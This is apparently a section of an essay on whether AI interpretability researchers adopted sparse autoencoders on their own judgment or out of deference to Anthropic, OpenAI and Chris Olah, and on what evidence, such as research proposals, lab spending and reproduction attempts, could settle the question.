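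### How far researchers deferred to the labs

Outsiders had to trust Anthropic and OpenAI about what their researchers had found in Sonnet and GPT-4, but they could test SAEs for themselves on a small open model before deciding whether to work on the method.

A commenter under the Google DeepMind essay blames a "genius worship culture" around Chris Olah for the dominance of SAEs and calls the disappointing outcome entirely foreseeable. The commenter, who had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved problems in AI safety, had been skeptical for years and deserves credit for that. But the comment doesn't name anyone who chose SAEs out of admiration for Olah, and an opponent of the method would have trouble knowing why others chose it.

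The accounts of people who did choose SAEs are more useful. DeepMind's team adopted the method because it hoped to read any activation, a reason based on the method's promise rather than on who invented it. The team also thanks its colleague Rohin Shah for being right about many of its new principles well before the rest of the team, and credits Casper, Potts and others with making similar points earlier. The team therefore had access to good criticism but acted on it only after getting poor results of its own, which looks more like confidence in its own judgment than deference to Anthropic's.

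Cammarata, who now argues that most neurons are readable without an SAE, gives an account that better fits the charge of deference. Cammarata writes that the standard examples of superposition "convinced much of the field, including me". Cammarata had found one of those examples with Olah, and so wasn't deferring to anyone. But if Cammarata is right that they misread it, many later researchers inherited the mistake from a few people whose work they admired, and built a research program on it. They could have done this even while thinking carefully, because they trusted well-chosen examples.

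Researchers discussed the method's weaknesses in public. In 2024 Bushnaq warned that inserting one of the best available SAEs into a model usually left it predicting text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute, and that using SAEs at several layers could make this worse. Bushnaq thought many people outside interpretability did not realize this. Nanda agreed and added that researchers did not know how to evaluate an SAE's quality. Anyone who followed these discussions had good reason for caution, but a student who had only read the announcements or talked to Golden Gate Claude would have seen little of this.

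The number of LessWrong posts about SAEs began to fall four months before DeepMind's announcement, which also suggests that researchers were judging SAEs for themselves. If most had been following the big labs, they would probably have waited for a signal from one of them.

### Evidence that would decide it

Research proposals from 2024 would show how much researchers deferred to others' judgment. Applicants who had compared an SAE with a probe, or who explained why their project did not depend on that comparison, were judging for themselves. If most applicants instead relied on the Sonnet paper and a few striking features, the critics' case would be much stronger.

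Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind could show whether SAEs were a better use of resources than probes and steering vectors by publishing how much staff time and computing power they spent on each method, along with the safety findings that depended on it. They should report 2024 separately, because the alternatives improved so much afterwards.

Researchers could also test whether the later tools needed SAEs by trying to reproduce the main discoveries from attribution graphs, such as the planned rhyme, using only neurons and the methods available in early 2024. If they succeeded at a similar cost, the large dictionaries were unnecessary. If they failed, and auditors with SAEs kept finding problems that auditors with cheaper tools missed, the money spent on SAEs produced results that the field could not have gotten otherwise.
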